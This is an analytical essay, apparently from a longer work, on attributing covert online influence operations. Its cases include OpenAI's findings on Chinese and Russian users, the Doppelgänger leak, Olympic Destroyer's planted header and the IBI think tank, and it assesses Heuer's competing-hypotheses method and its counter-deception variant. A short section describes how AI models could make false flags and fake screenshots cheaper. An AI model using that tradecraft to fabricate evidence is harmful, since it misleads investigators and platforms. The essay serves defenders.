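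Boasting is more plausible for the figures on staff and effort, which superiors can't easily check either. The 300 operators may all be full-time, or they may include police officers who posted only one comment. The number of posts does little to settle this. If the unit that made 50,000 posts was the whole provincial team, each operator posted about 167 times on average. The operator in Pakistan, with a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account, would reach that number with one account in nine days. The Western posts alone would not require 300 people, but the user also described millions of posts on Chinese networks, so the team may have been busy there.

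The tiny audience is consistent with all three explanations. Real operations often fail to attract an audience, a user who is boasting has no results to show, and a forger needs only enough posts for an investigator to find. The audience's size is therefore almost no help in judging whether the user told the truth, though it does help in judging the campaign's impact.

A plant is the least likely explanation, mainly because of the effort involved, but different claims may have different explanations. OpenAI has good evidence that the user had inside knowledge of a real campaign against Takaichi. It has weaker evidence that the same organisation carried out the older attacks on dissidents, and only one person's word that hundreds of staff were involved.

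OpenAI concedes that it cannot prove or disprove everything the user wrote, but concludes that the activity gives a "clear and consistent picture" of Chinese law enforcement's methods. Consistency is weak support when most of the picture comes from one person. The news coverage was even less cautious. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, calling the effort "industrialized". CyberScoop wrote that a law enforcement agency had uploaded the status reports, but OpenAI had tied them only to an individual associated with law enforcement.

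### Contractors who describe their own work

Private contractors have an even clearer reason to exaggerate, because they need clients to renew their contracts. In September 2024, Germany's *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Estonia's Delfi and other European outlets reported on a large leak of internal files from the Social Design Agency, one of the two companies behind Doppelgänger. The company claimed that its bots produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year, or about 280,000 a day.

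Thomas Rid, who studies the history of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, examined the files and argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the company exaggerated its success and so misled its sponsors in Moscow. It collected Western news stories and official warnings about Doppelgänger and presented them as proof that the campaign worked. By this account, anxious Western coverage helped the company more than its posts did. A takedown report that repeats an operator's figures may therefore end up in the operator's next funding request.

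Rid's argument is about the campaign's effects, and outsiders had already confirmed that the campaign existed. EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed Doppelgänger's imitations of European news websites in 2022, two years before the leak. In the same month as the leak, the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains and published internal company documents to support the seizure. If the FBI obtained its copies separately from the journalists, a forger would have had to deceive both. The sensible reading is that the files are genuine and the company did much of the work it described, but its claims about influence deserve little trust.

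The GoLaxy documents are harder to judge. In August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of material from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appeared to use AI to build personas and tailor propaganda to individuals. The documents mentioned profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy told *The New York Times* that it was not building a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, and called the newspaper's information about it misinformation.

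The company's denial is weak evidence. A company would deny running covert propaganda for the Chinese government whether or not it had done so, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A denial that outsiders could test, such as an offer to let auditors inspect the software, would be stronger evidence.

Whether a leaked document came from the company is a separate question from whether its contents are true. A genuine sales brochure can describe a product that barely works. Likewise, genuine profiles of politicians would show that GoLaxy collected information about them, which lobbying firms also do, but not that it targeted them with propaganda. Investigators could compare the Social Design Agency's files with the websites it left behind. To confirm the GoLaxy documents in the same way, they would need a set of accounts whose posts, dates and targets match the documents.

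### Two false flags

Exaggerated evidence usually still points to the right culprit, but a false flag is planted to implicate someone else. The best-documented online false flag was part of a sabotage attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. During the opening ceremony on 9 February, a malicious program later named Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' computer systems. Researchers soon found similarities to programs by North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers.

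The most convincing clue was the "Rich header", a hidden list of the tools used to build a program, which Microsoft's programming tools leave in the finished file. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in a program by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, compared the header with the rest of Olympic Destroyer and found that the listed tools could not have built it, which showed that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program.

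An exact header match was very unlikely to occur by chance, but a forger who copied the header would always produce one. The likelihood ratio was therefore enormous for North Korea against chance, but about 1 for North Korea against a forger who wanted to frame it. At first, few people considered the second comparison, so the match seemed close to proof.

The attackers took less care with their servers. Michael Matonis, then at the security company FireEye, traced the server addresses behind infected documents the attackers had sent and found a web domain used in Russian attempts to hack American election systems in 2016. In October 2020, the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this and other attacks. The attackers could plant false evidence in their own program, but they could not change what other people had already recorded about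 their servers.

The second case involved American political operatives. In October 2017, during a US Senate race in Alabama, more than 1,000 accounts with Russian names or Russian-language profiles suddenly followed the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, on Twitter. The press reported it as apparent Russian support, while Moore's campaign blamed Democrats. In December 2018, *The New York Times* obtained an internal report on a secret project to help Moore's Democratic opponent, Doug Jones. In it, the operatives wrote that they had run a "false flag" operation to plant the idea that a Russian botnet was promoting Moore.

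Jonathon Morgan, who took part in the project, ran New Knowledge, a company that investigated Russian disinformation. He called the project a small experiment, said the botnet did "not ring a bell", and said others had written the internal report. The Jones campaign said it had known nothing about the project.

This false flag needed very little skill, since anyone can buy followers and giving them Cyrillic names costs nothing extra. It worked because it matched what reporters already expected a year after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. Asking who would gain if the public thought Russia supported Moore would have immediately put his opponents among the suspects. But the answer alone would not have been enough to rule out Russia, since real Russian operators also do things that backfire.

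The internal report is an operator's account of its own success, so investigators should test it as they would the Chinese status reports. Other evidence confirms that the followers existed, and several people involved have acknowledged the project. The main evidence that the project's members were behind the followers is the internal report, whose authors had a reason to claim credit for a story that had made national news.

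### One faulty source or a coordinated deception

At MITRE, an American research organisation, Stech and Elsässer distinguished between local deception (a fault in one source) and global deception (coordinated across many). This distinction helps to sort these cases. Both kinds have a counterpart in denial, which hides real events instead of showing false ones.

To tell local from global deception with this method, analysts list the events that a coordinated deception would cause. For each piece of evidence, they then estimate how likely they would be to see that evidence if the event had happened and if it had not.

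If a Chinese official exaggerated in the log, the fault would be local. Colleagues' records, platform data and the other provinces' reports would not contain the same exaggerations, unless everyone inflated their figures in the same way. A planted log would be part of a global deception, which would also need fake posts, accounts old enough to fit the story, and perhaps similar stories in another AI company's logs. OpenAI can't easily tell these possibilities apart with only one account. If Anthropic or Google found a second official who described the same campaigns but gave different staff numbers, that would be good evidence that the campaigns were real and that at least one official's numbers were wrong.

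The number of clues matters less than the number of separate parties a deceiver would have to control. Olympic Destroyer contained several clues that pointed to North Korea, but the attackers had put all of them in one program. The Social Design Agency's many files all came from one company, so an inflated figure repeated in a thousand of them still has only one source. A deceiver would find it harder to fake records held separately by a bank, a platform and a domain registrar.

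### Whether AI makes it cheaper to imitate another operator

AI makes some parts of a false flag easier. A forger no longer needs a Russian speaker to write Russian instructions for a fake manager, or to imitate the mistakes a Russian might make in English. Takedown reports also help forgers, since they describe an operation's topics, phrases and posting habits in enough detail for a model to copy them.

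Even rare forgery can weaken a clue. Suppose a Russian-sounding mistake appears in 40% of Russian operations and, by accident, in 2% of other operations, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If AI leads a few operators to fake the mistake, so that it appears in 5% of other operations, the ratio falls to 8.

The two earlier false flags suggest, though, that the main obstacle was making the rest of the evidence match the planted clues, not writing. Copying a header and buying followers with Russian names were both easy without AI. AI helps less with the rest of the evidence, because it cannot give a new account a history from last January, change the devices in a platform's records or erase an old domain registration.

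There seems to be no well-documented public case of an operator using AI to frame another operator, but a successful one would probably go unrecognised. The Chinese network that posed as Taiwanese volunteers came fairly close. However, Meta's account does not show that AI produced the disguise, and the network seems to have been trying to pass as genuine local people rather than to frame another operator.

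The nearest evidence comes from the "cyber special operations" reports. The user suggested that operators had sent platforms false complaints about dissidents, with AI-generated "screenshots" as proof. OpenAI does not report finding any of these complaints. If this happened, operators are already using AI to fake evidence to deceive platform staff, although their purpose was to silence critics. Faking a screenshot to implicate a rival troll farm would take no more skill. Because a screenshot alone now proves very little, platforms should check complaints against their own records of the posts and accounts involved.

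A forger who uses a hosted model also risks leaving evidence with the AI company, which may keep a record of the prompts. A request to write like a tired Russian contractor, with typical mistakes, is much more incriminating than the mistakes themselves. The forger can avoid this risk by using an open-weight model, and investigators then have to rely on servers, payments and account histories again.

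## Weighing rival explanations of the same evidence

Even genuine evidence usually fits more than one explanation. For example, Russian speakers almost certainly promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI), the supposed think tank that OpenAI linked to Russia in August 2026, but they could have worked for the Russian state, a private client or somebody in Israel. The best-known procedure for comparing such explanations is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every explanation and look for evidence that rules explanations out.

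### A think tank in Tel Aviv

The International Burke Institute (IBI) calls itself an "expert community" and gives an address in Tel Aviv. Its main product is the Burke Sovereignty Index, which scores nearly 200 countries in seven areas, from politics to "cognitive sovereignty". *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026) reports that the index ranks the United States first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth. A cruder propagandist would have put Russia first. The institute's country reports are less restrained, and one compares France under President Macron to a safe whose contents are being sold off.

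OpenAI found the operation through AI-generated social media posts. Users very likely in Russia asked ChatGPT in Russian for comments promoting IBI, mostly in English and with no sign of a Russian author. The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The articles on IBI's website, including the one with the "Svetofor coalition" slip, did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's listed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

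Two of the users also worked on other projects. One generated German posts for "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The other made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. These channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, while IBI's own accounts had few.

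The case is harder to judge because OpenAI found online traces suggesting that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how they were related to the institute or to the operators in Russia. IBI denies any role in a foreign operation. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*, it said it had deliberately chosen Israel as a natural setting for independent thought. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that nobody signed the statement and that IBI names no founder or leader.

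### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, set out the procedure in a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. He thought most analysts choose the answer that seems likeliest and then check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, but much of the same evidence would also support other answers. His alternative has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
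2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and move evidence that does not help to choose between them to a separate list.
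5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that came second and third.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

In step 3, the analyst works across the rows, one piece of evidence at a time, to find which items are diagnostic, meaning that they help to choose between explanations. Heuer compares evidence that is not diagnostic to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. Neither IBI's denial nor GoLaxy's is diagnostic.

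In step 5, the analyst works down the columns and counts the evidence inconsistent with each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the best, because an analyst can easily compile a long list of consistent evidence for almost any hypothesis. Heuer treats this count as only a rough ranking, since some inconsistencies matter far more than others.

He also distinguishes disproved hypotheses from unproven ones. Analysts should keep an unproven hypothesis on the list, but they can drop it after a systematic search finds no evidence for it. His main example is deception, since a competent deceiver would leave little evidence.

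For IBI, four hypotheses cover most of the possibilities:

- **State-linked sponsor:** Russian operators ran IBI for the Russian state or a body close to it.
- **Private client:** Russian contractors ran it for a company or a wealthy individual.
- **Israeli-run institute:** people in Israel ran it and hired promoters in Russia.
- **Imitators:** a team from somewhere else pretended to be Russian.

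Other explanations are possible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that IBI's response also raised the use of its name by third parties, so strangers may have promoted a genuine institute without its knowledge. A full analysis would give that explanation its own column.

With Heuer's basic marks, nearly every cell in this matrix would be "consistent". Russian prompts fit all four hypotheses, since even imitators would write in Russian if they expected OpenAI to look. Counting inconsistencies would therefore hardly separate the hypotheses. It could even favour the imitation hypothesis, because almost any clue is consistent with a clever forgery.

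### The krypton problem

Stech and Elsässer argue that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can make analysts easier to deceive. An analyst who asks how likely each hypothesis is given the evidence may never ask how often the same evidence appears when the hypothesis is false. A deceiver can exploit this by faking evidence that people associate with an activity.

Their example treats krypton gas as a by-product of uranium enrichment, so an analyst who finds it in a Middle Eastern country might conclude that the country probably has a nuclear weapons programme. (In fact, the telltale isotope, krypton-85, comes from nuclear fission and escapes mainly when a plant reprocesses spent fuel, but the argument still works.) But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a country with many pipelines may release plenty of it. The government might also release some on purpose, as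 a cheap way to deter its neighbours.

Suppose that one such country in ten enriches uranium, and that inspectors would detect krypton in 90% of the countries that do and 5% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 18, and finding krypton raises the probability of enrichment from 10% to 67%. If pipelines raise the 5% to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the same finding raises the probability only to 14%.

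Stech and Elsässer call their corrected version ACH-CD, for counter-deception. It differs from the basic procedure in three ways. The list of hypotheses must include suitable forms of deception, plus a catch-all called "Other". For each piece of evidence, the analyst must estimate how likely it would be to appear if the hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false. A computer program then ranks possible observations by the ratio of these two probabilities, so that analysts know what to look for next. The highest-ranked observations often include some whose absence would be revealing.

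With several hypotheses, the probability of the evidence if one of them is false is an average over its rivals, weighted by how probable each rival is:

**P(E | not H₁) = [P(H₂) × P(E | H₂) + P(H₃) × P(E | H₃) + …] ÷ [P(H₂) + P(H₃) + …]**

The criticism is a little unfair to Heuer. His chapter suggests that analysts could put a probability in each cell and add a scale for how easily someone might fake each item. An analyst who did both would have most of ACH-CD. But Heuer made these refinements optional, and an analyst in a hurry will stick to pluses and minuses.

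Stech and Elsässer tried their method on the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when American carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet that expected to surprise them. They gave the ambush a starting probability of 9% and the Japanese planners' favoured scenario 70%. Adding the evidence Japan had before the battle raised the probability of an ambush to 98%. For instance, American radio traffic suggested that the carriers were in the South Pacific, but no Japanese scout had seen one there since 17 May.

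Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle ended when they chose the probabilities, which makes this result less impressive than it looks. The two methods gave similar results when they only counted the evidence. Ordinary ACH had ten items for an ambush and seven against, and ACH-CD had nine for and seven against. The example shows that a Japanese analyst could have built a strong case for an ambush, but it doesn't show that an analyst using ACH-CD would have built one.

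### A matrix for the Burke Institute

The matrix below gives the probability of finding each piece of evidence if each hypothesis were true. The percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and another analyst could reasonably choose others.

| Evidence | State-linked sponsor | Private client | Israeli-run institute | Imitators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Russian, from users very likely in Russia | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
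| Orders to hide signs of Russian | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| "Svetofor coalition" on the website | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 34 of 36 sampled articles copied | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Real people in Israel who may represent IBI | 30% | 30% | 90% | 15% |
| The same users worked on political Telegram channels | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A Russian company's earlier plan for a think tank in Israel | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

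The three language clues are evidence only against the imitators. A contractor with a private client writes the same Russian as one with a state client. If all four hypotheses start out equally likely, the chance of Russian prompts without a state-linked sponsor is the average of 90%, 90% and 30%, or 70%. The likelihood ratio for a state-linked sponsor is then 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3, so the language clues, though the most quotable evidence in the case, hardly help determine whether the Russian state was involved. The "Svetofor" slip also fits an author in Israel, where more than a million people speak Russian.

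The copied articles are weak evidence against IBI being a genuine institute. IBI says it keeps an open-access library with full attribution, which would explain the copying but not the wrong names. OpenAI found an article on migration by Meghan Benton, Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan and Kate Hooper that IBI had attributed to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. OpenAI suggests that whoever ran the site wanted to obscure where the content came from. The similar names suggest a simpler explanation, that a person or program confused Kate Howell with Kate Hooper. This kind of mistake is possible under every hypothesis, though a real institute should have more reason to correct it.

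IBI's list of experts was no more reliable. Radim Polčák, a vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, told Šlerka that he had nothing to do with the institute.

The people in Israel are the best evidence that the institute is Israeli-run. They may have founded it, or they may be employees who don't know who pays them, like the staff of the research centre in Latin America. Israeli companies also sell this kind of work. Meta reported an influence-for-hire operation in Israel alongside IBI, and removed more than 1,200 of the operation's Facebook and Instagram accounts.

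The Telegram channels make a state-linked sponsor more likely, because someone who only wanted to promote an index would have little use for political channels about five countries. The users might instead have had two clients, but this is less likely because some of the channels shared IBI's posts.

### The plan that came first

The last row of the matrix comes from a leaked document. Šlerka obtained a plan for a think tank in Israel, written by the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelgänger. Its metadata gives a creation date of 28 December 2024. The company's staff complained that Russian narratives lacked a source that Western media would consider legitimate. They proposed an institute, founded by Israeli citizens with political science degrees, that would send its research to major Western outlets. Someone registered IBI's domain on 22 February 2025, less than two months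 after the plan was created.

This is a striking match, but Šlerka found no proof that the company runs IBI and no overlap between their technical infrastructure. Meta, which has tracked the Social Design Agency since 2022, said only that IBI had links to people in Russia and listed it separately from the company's campaigns. The lack of overlap and Meta's separate listing count somewhat against the idea that the company runs IBI, although it would presumably have tried to keep IBI's infrastructure separate from its own.

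The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translates a later planning file, a leaked list of the company's projects. The first project is a think tank whose English website was already online, with German, French and Spanish versions to follow. Each month, each site was supposed to publish 50 reworked reports from respected think tanks, six original articles and two original reports. IBI does borrow from respected institutions, but it mostly copied whole articles instead of reworking them, and the file doesn't name it. Investigators can look for sister sites in the other three languages. If these appeared with the same layout and index as IBI, the case against the company would be much stronger.

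Russia is not alone in using fake or heavily disguised think tanks. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which an American advertising firm runs with Israeli funding. The institute published more than 100 articles in its first month, apparently to influence chatbots' answers. An investigator who treats a fake think tank as a sign of Russian involvement is making the krypton mistake.

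### Counting one clue three times

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a valid score for each hypothesis only if the clues are independent given that hypothesis, and often they aren't. Suppose an investigator begins with even odds and finds three clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the clues are independent, the odds become 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1, a probability of 99%. If one choice by the operator produced all three, the second and third add no evidence, so the odds are 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

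Most cases lie somewhere in between. The investigator then has to ask how surprising each new clue is, given the clues already counted:

**combined ratio = ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2 given clue 1 × ratio for clue 3 given clues 1 and 2**

If the second clue has a likelihood ratio of only 2 once the first is known, and the third has a ratio of only 1.5 once the first two are known, the combined ratio is 5 × 2 × 1.5 = 15, which gives a probability of 94% when the prior odds are even.

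The three language clues in the IBI case are related, because a team posing as Russians would hire a Russian speaker, who would naturally write Russian prompts, might ask ChatGPT to disguise the English, and could easily leave a word like "svetofor" in a translation. Multiplying the three rows makes the evidence 18 times more probable with a state-linked sponsor than with imitators. Treating them as one clue reduces that ratio to about 3.

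Clues that look unrelated can also depend on each other. If the Social Design Agency carried out its plan, it would have looked for Israeli founders, so finding real people in Israel is more likely than the 30% given in the matrix. Raising that figure to 60% would mean that this evidence favors the Israeli-run hypothesis by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.

The next table shows what follows from the illustrative matrix if all four hypotheses start out equally likely:

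| Evidence counted | State-linked sponsor | Private client | Israeli-run institute | Imitators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as if independent | 77% | 13% | 10% | under 1% |
| Everything, with the language clues counted once | 76% | 13% | 9% | 2% |
| The same, without the leaked plan | 53% | 18% | 26% | 3% |
| The same, without the plan or the Telegram channels | 27% | 27% | 41% | 5% |

This is a numerical version of Heuer's sixth step, which checks how much a conclusion depends on a few items of evidence. The evidence still counts against the imitators after every change, but the case for a state-linked sponsor depends almost entirely on two rows. Both are open to doubt because the plan may have nothing to do with IBI and the channels may have belonged to another client. Without those rows, an Israeli-run institute ranks first. It is therefore much safer to conclude that the operators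 were Russian than that this was a Russian state operation.

State and private clients are also hard to separate. According to Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*, the Social Design Agency has also run campaigns for large Russian companies such as Gazprom Neft, whose majority owner is a state-controlled group. ACH-CD needs mutually exclusive hypotheses, and a contractor with both kinds of client makes it hard to treat state and private sponsorship that way.

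The attributions by OpenAI and Meta are not fully independent, because Meta started from OpenAI's lead before finding links of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations separately found that at least three of its current and former experts whom IBI had listed had never heard of the institute. This is further evidence that the list of experts was fake, but it is not evidence of a Russian sponsor.

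### Experiments on ACH

Heuer called ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in a book that collects articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. He based the articles on other people's research in cognitive psychology. Most of the experiments on ACH itself came later, and their results have been unfavorable.

Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people evidence about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa and asked them to judge the cause. Participants tended to give more weight to evidence that supported what they already believed. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced this bias, but only among participants with no professional experience in analysis. Because the 24 participants were divided by method and experience, each comparison depended on a handful of people.

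Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported a larger test in 2018, involving 50 intelligence analysts. They trained a randomly chosen group in ACH and let the others work as they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, using information about how common various characteristics were in each tribe. The researchers then compared the analysts' estimates with the correct answer, calculated from Bayes' rule. They found that the ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in its conclusions.

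Dhami et al. (2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. Dhami and her colleagues also note that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are much more common than others, as they were in this experiment. That made the test harder for ACH but still fair, because real investigations also have uneven base rates.

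Two simple statistical steps helped far more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the results across analysts, which together cut the average error by 61%. An AI company could easily do this by giving several investigators the same case file, collecting their probabilities before they talk to each other, and averaging the results.

Evidence in an investigation is seldom as clean as the tribe data, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence from sources of varying reliability. Their 227 participants judged the probabilities of two rival hypotheses. The judgments of ACH users were no more coherent than those of people who used no technique. ACH users also tended to give weight to evidence that did little to distinguish the hypotheses, the error ACH is supposed to prevent.

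Karvetski and Mandel ran another experiment that year with Daniel Irwin, comparing ACH with a method that led participants through the parts of Bayes' rule. Neither method improved accuracy or helped participants deal with correlated evidence. The result also counts against ACH-CD, because it too relies on analysts to estimate probabilities correctly. Analysts are right to ask how likely they would be to see krypton without enrichment, but they still have to estimate that probability themselves.

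Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence analysts in 2016 and 2017. In results she published in 2019, ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias or let the order of the evidence sway them. In a 2020 book, she argued instead for improving the conditions in which analysts work.

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found only seven articles on ACH, describing six experiments. It concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgments and may even reduce it. Some parts of the procedure might still help. Six experiments are few for a method that intelligence agencies have taught for decades. The evidence against ACH is therefore limited, though there is even less evidence for it.

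### What defenders can say

At least one study found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) offered a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, made the comparison, and the Joint Military Intelligence College published it in 2000 (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Later experiments have mostly failed to find such an advantage.

A better defence is that the experiments test only part of what ACH is for. They usually supply the hypotheses, whereas real investigators have to think of them. An investigator who never considers an Israeli-run institute cannot give it the right probability. The experiments also don't reproduce an investigation that lasts months, in which someone may have planted the best clue. A weaker argument is that if trained analysts skip steps, as they did in the tribe experiment, a poor result may reflect the training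 more than the method. It is weaker because a method that trained analysts don't follow is not much use to an agency.

Heuer wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. He valued the matrix partly as an audit trail, which lets other people see what the analyst considered and where they disagree with the analyst. The audit trail is useful even if the matrix doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who thinks the Telegram channels belonged to a separate client can change one row of the IBI matrix and see whether the conclusion changes, which is hard to do with a paragraph that only calls the operation Russian.

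*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that Heuer and Pherson offer psychological tricks instead of an account of sound reasoning. It recommends abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation, which would direct attention to how well a hypothesis explains the evidence as a whole. But investigators would still need to know how often the same evidence appears when the hypothesis is false, because a plausible account of Russian involvement can seem to explain evidence that has nothing to do with Russia.

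Language models could do some of the work. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested models on intelligence problems spread over many documents, with an added memory that tracked several lines of investigation. It found that the models of the time were not good enough to support analysts by themselves. Models have improved a lot since then, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether a recent one makes ACH more accurate.

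A model would probably be most useful for suggesting hypotheses that the investigators had missed. Using it to fill in the matrix is riskier. Averaging worked in the tribe experiment because different analysts made different mistakes, but 20 answers from one model are likely to share the same mistakes. A model trained on hundreds of takedown reports about Russia may be biased toward attributing the next operation to Russia, and averaging 20 of its answers would leave most of that bias in place.

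## From the operator to the sponsor

Many public attributions name a middleman but not the sponsor. Pamment and Smith examined Disinfodex, a database of takedowns by the large platforms. Public relations, marketing and communications companies accounted for about 21% of the attributed operations, media organisations for 18%, intelligence agencies and militaries for 13%, and governments for only 7%. A marketing firm seldom has its own reasons to run fake accounts about a foreign election, so somebody was presumably paying most of these companies. A platform's technical data rarely reveals the client, and Pamment and Smith thought that only outside evidence, such as financial trails or private messages, could confirm who it was.

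Knowing where operators are located may not be enough to identify their sponsor. Suppose a Telegram post in Russian accuses Ukraine's government of stealing Western aid. A contractor's employee may have written it to meet a quota, or a volunteer may have copied it from a channel that supplies ready-made comments. The owner of a news site may have published it because he believes it or because it brings in advertising money. An intelligence officer may have written it on duty. All four could live in St Petersburg and publish identical posts. An analyst cannot tell from the post alone who gave the instructions, who paid or who could have stopped it.

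### Degrees of state involvement

In 2012, Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed a ten-step scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. He argued that policymakers mostly need to know which government to blame, and can often determine this without knowing who carried out the attack. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint study for a NATO research centre in Riga and a Ukrainian centre for strategic communications, adapts the scale.

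Healey's first two steps describe states that forbid such attacks and either help to stop them or lack the means to. The other eight matter more here:

| Step | What the state does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows about the operation and does nothing | Officials knew and did not act |
| Encouraged | Encourages outsiders who run the operation themselves | Officials endorse or repeat its claims |
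| Shaped | Gives outsiders some support, such as informal coordination | Contacts with officials; claims that change when the official line does |
| Coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Contracts, shared information, technical help |
| Ordered | Has outsiders run the operation on its behalf | Proof of command and control |
| Rogue-conducted | Has officials who run it without the government's approval | Official involvement, and proof that nobody had approved it |
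| Executed | Runs it with its own staff | Government staff and infrastructure |
| Integrated | Combines its own staff with outside proxies | The same, plus proof that the proxies work as part of the force |

Evidence for "encouraged" is easy to find but weak, because politicians repeat popular claims that they had no part in spreading. Most of the evidence for "coordinated" and above consists of private documents, so an investigator with only public material will struggle to establish more than "shaped", even if the sponsor was more involved.

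Smith and colleagues doubt that the lowest steps carry over from cyberattacks to influence operations. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but posting misleading opinions usually isn't, and a democracy can't stop every such post without restricting free speech. If a government shared responsibility for every operation it ignored, Pakistan's would be partly to blame when a marketing firm in Lahore posted misleading opinions about Argentina.

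International law sets a stricter test. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of European and Chinese experts, separates technical, political and legal attribution. Only legal attribution can help to establish that a state committed a wrongful act, which also requires showing that the act broke an international obligation. Legal attribution is hard to establish when the people involved are not officials. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Nicaraguan contra rebels did, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them, because responsibility required effective control of the operations in question. By that standard, an "ordered" operation would probably count as the state's own conduct, an "encouraged" or "shaped" one would not, and a "coordinated" one often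 would not.

### Sorting the evidence

Pamment and Smith's Information Influence Attribution Framework (2022) sorts evidence by type and by who holds it. *A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) updated it but kept this structure.

| Source | Technical evidence | Behavioural evidence | Contextual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Domain owners, network addresses, business ties | Patterns of posting and sharing | Claims, language, political timing, who benefits |
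| Proprietary | A platform's internal data | Activity in closed groups, attempts to evade detection | Similarities to earlier takedowns |
| Classified | Intercepted signals, platform data obtained by warrant | Intercepts and informants' reports on how a group works | Secret political assessments |

A fourth column, the legal and ethical assessment, covers what to publish. Researchers have to consider libel, privacy and their own safety, while companies weigh their commercial interests and governments weigh the risks to their secret sources and diplomatic relations. In 2020, according to press reports that Pamment and Smith cite, the EU's diplomatic service softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. A public report that names no sponsor may therefore reflect caution rather than a lack of evidence. Smith and colleagues note that political leaders also sometimes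 name a culprit on fairly weak evidence.

They also rank attributions by precision, from those that identify only the country where the operators are based to those that identify the individuals, their employer and the government they worked for.

Pamment and Smith give an invented example of how an outsider might move up these levels. A researcher joins a closed social media group that spreads false claims about vaccines and traces several accounts to a web domain owned by a PR company. The researcher then finds a relevant contract on the company's website. Technical evidence links the accounts to the company, but the researcher can identify the client only because the company was careless or proud enough to mention the contract.

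This example shows a weakness in the matrix, which records what kind of evidence an investigator has but not which claim the evidence supports. An investigator could fill every technical box with logins, addresses and Page administrators, which are all evidence of where the operators are, and still know nothing about who paid them. It would help to note beside each item whether it bears on coordination, location, organisation or state direction.

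### The framework on Russian cases

Smith and colleagues tried the framework on several Russian operations. The most convincing result concerns RT and Sputnik, two Russian state media outlets that the EU banned in 2022. New websites soon carried their content to European readers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, counted a site as part of RT's network only if it matched at least two technical indicators, such as a shared network address and Google Analytics account. Unrelated sites would have little reason to send their visitor statistics to the same account. Because the Russian state openly funds RT, evidence that links a site to RT also links it to the state.

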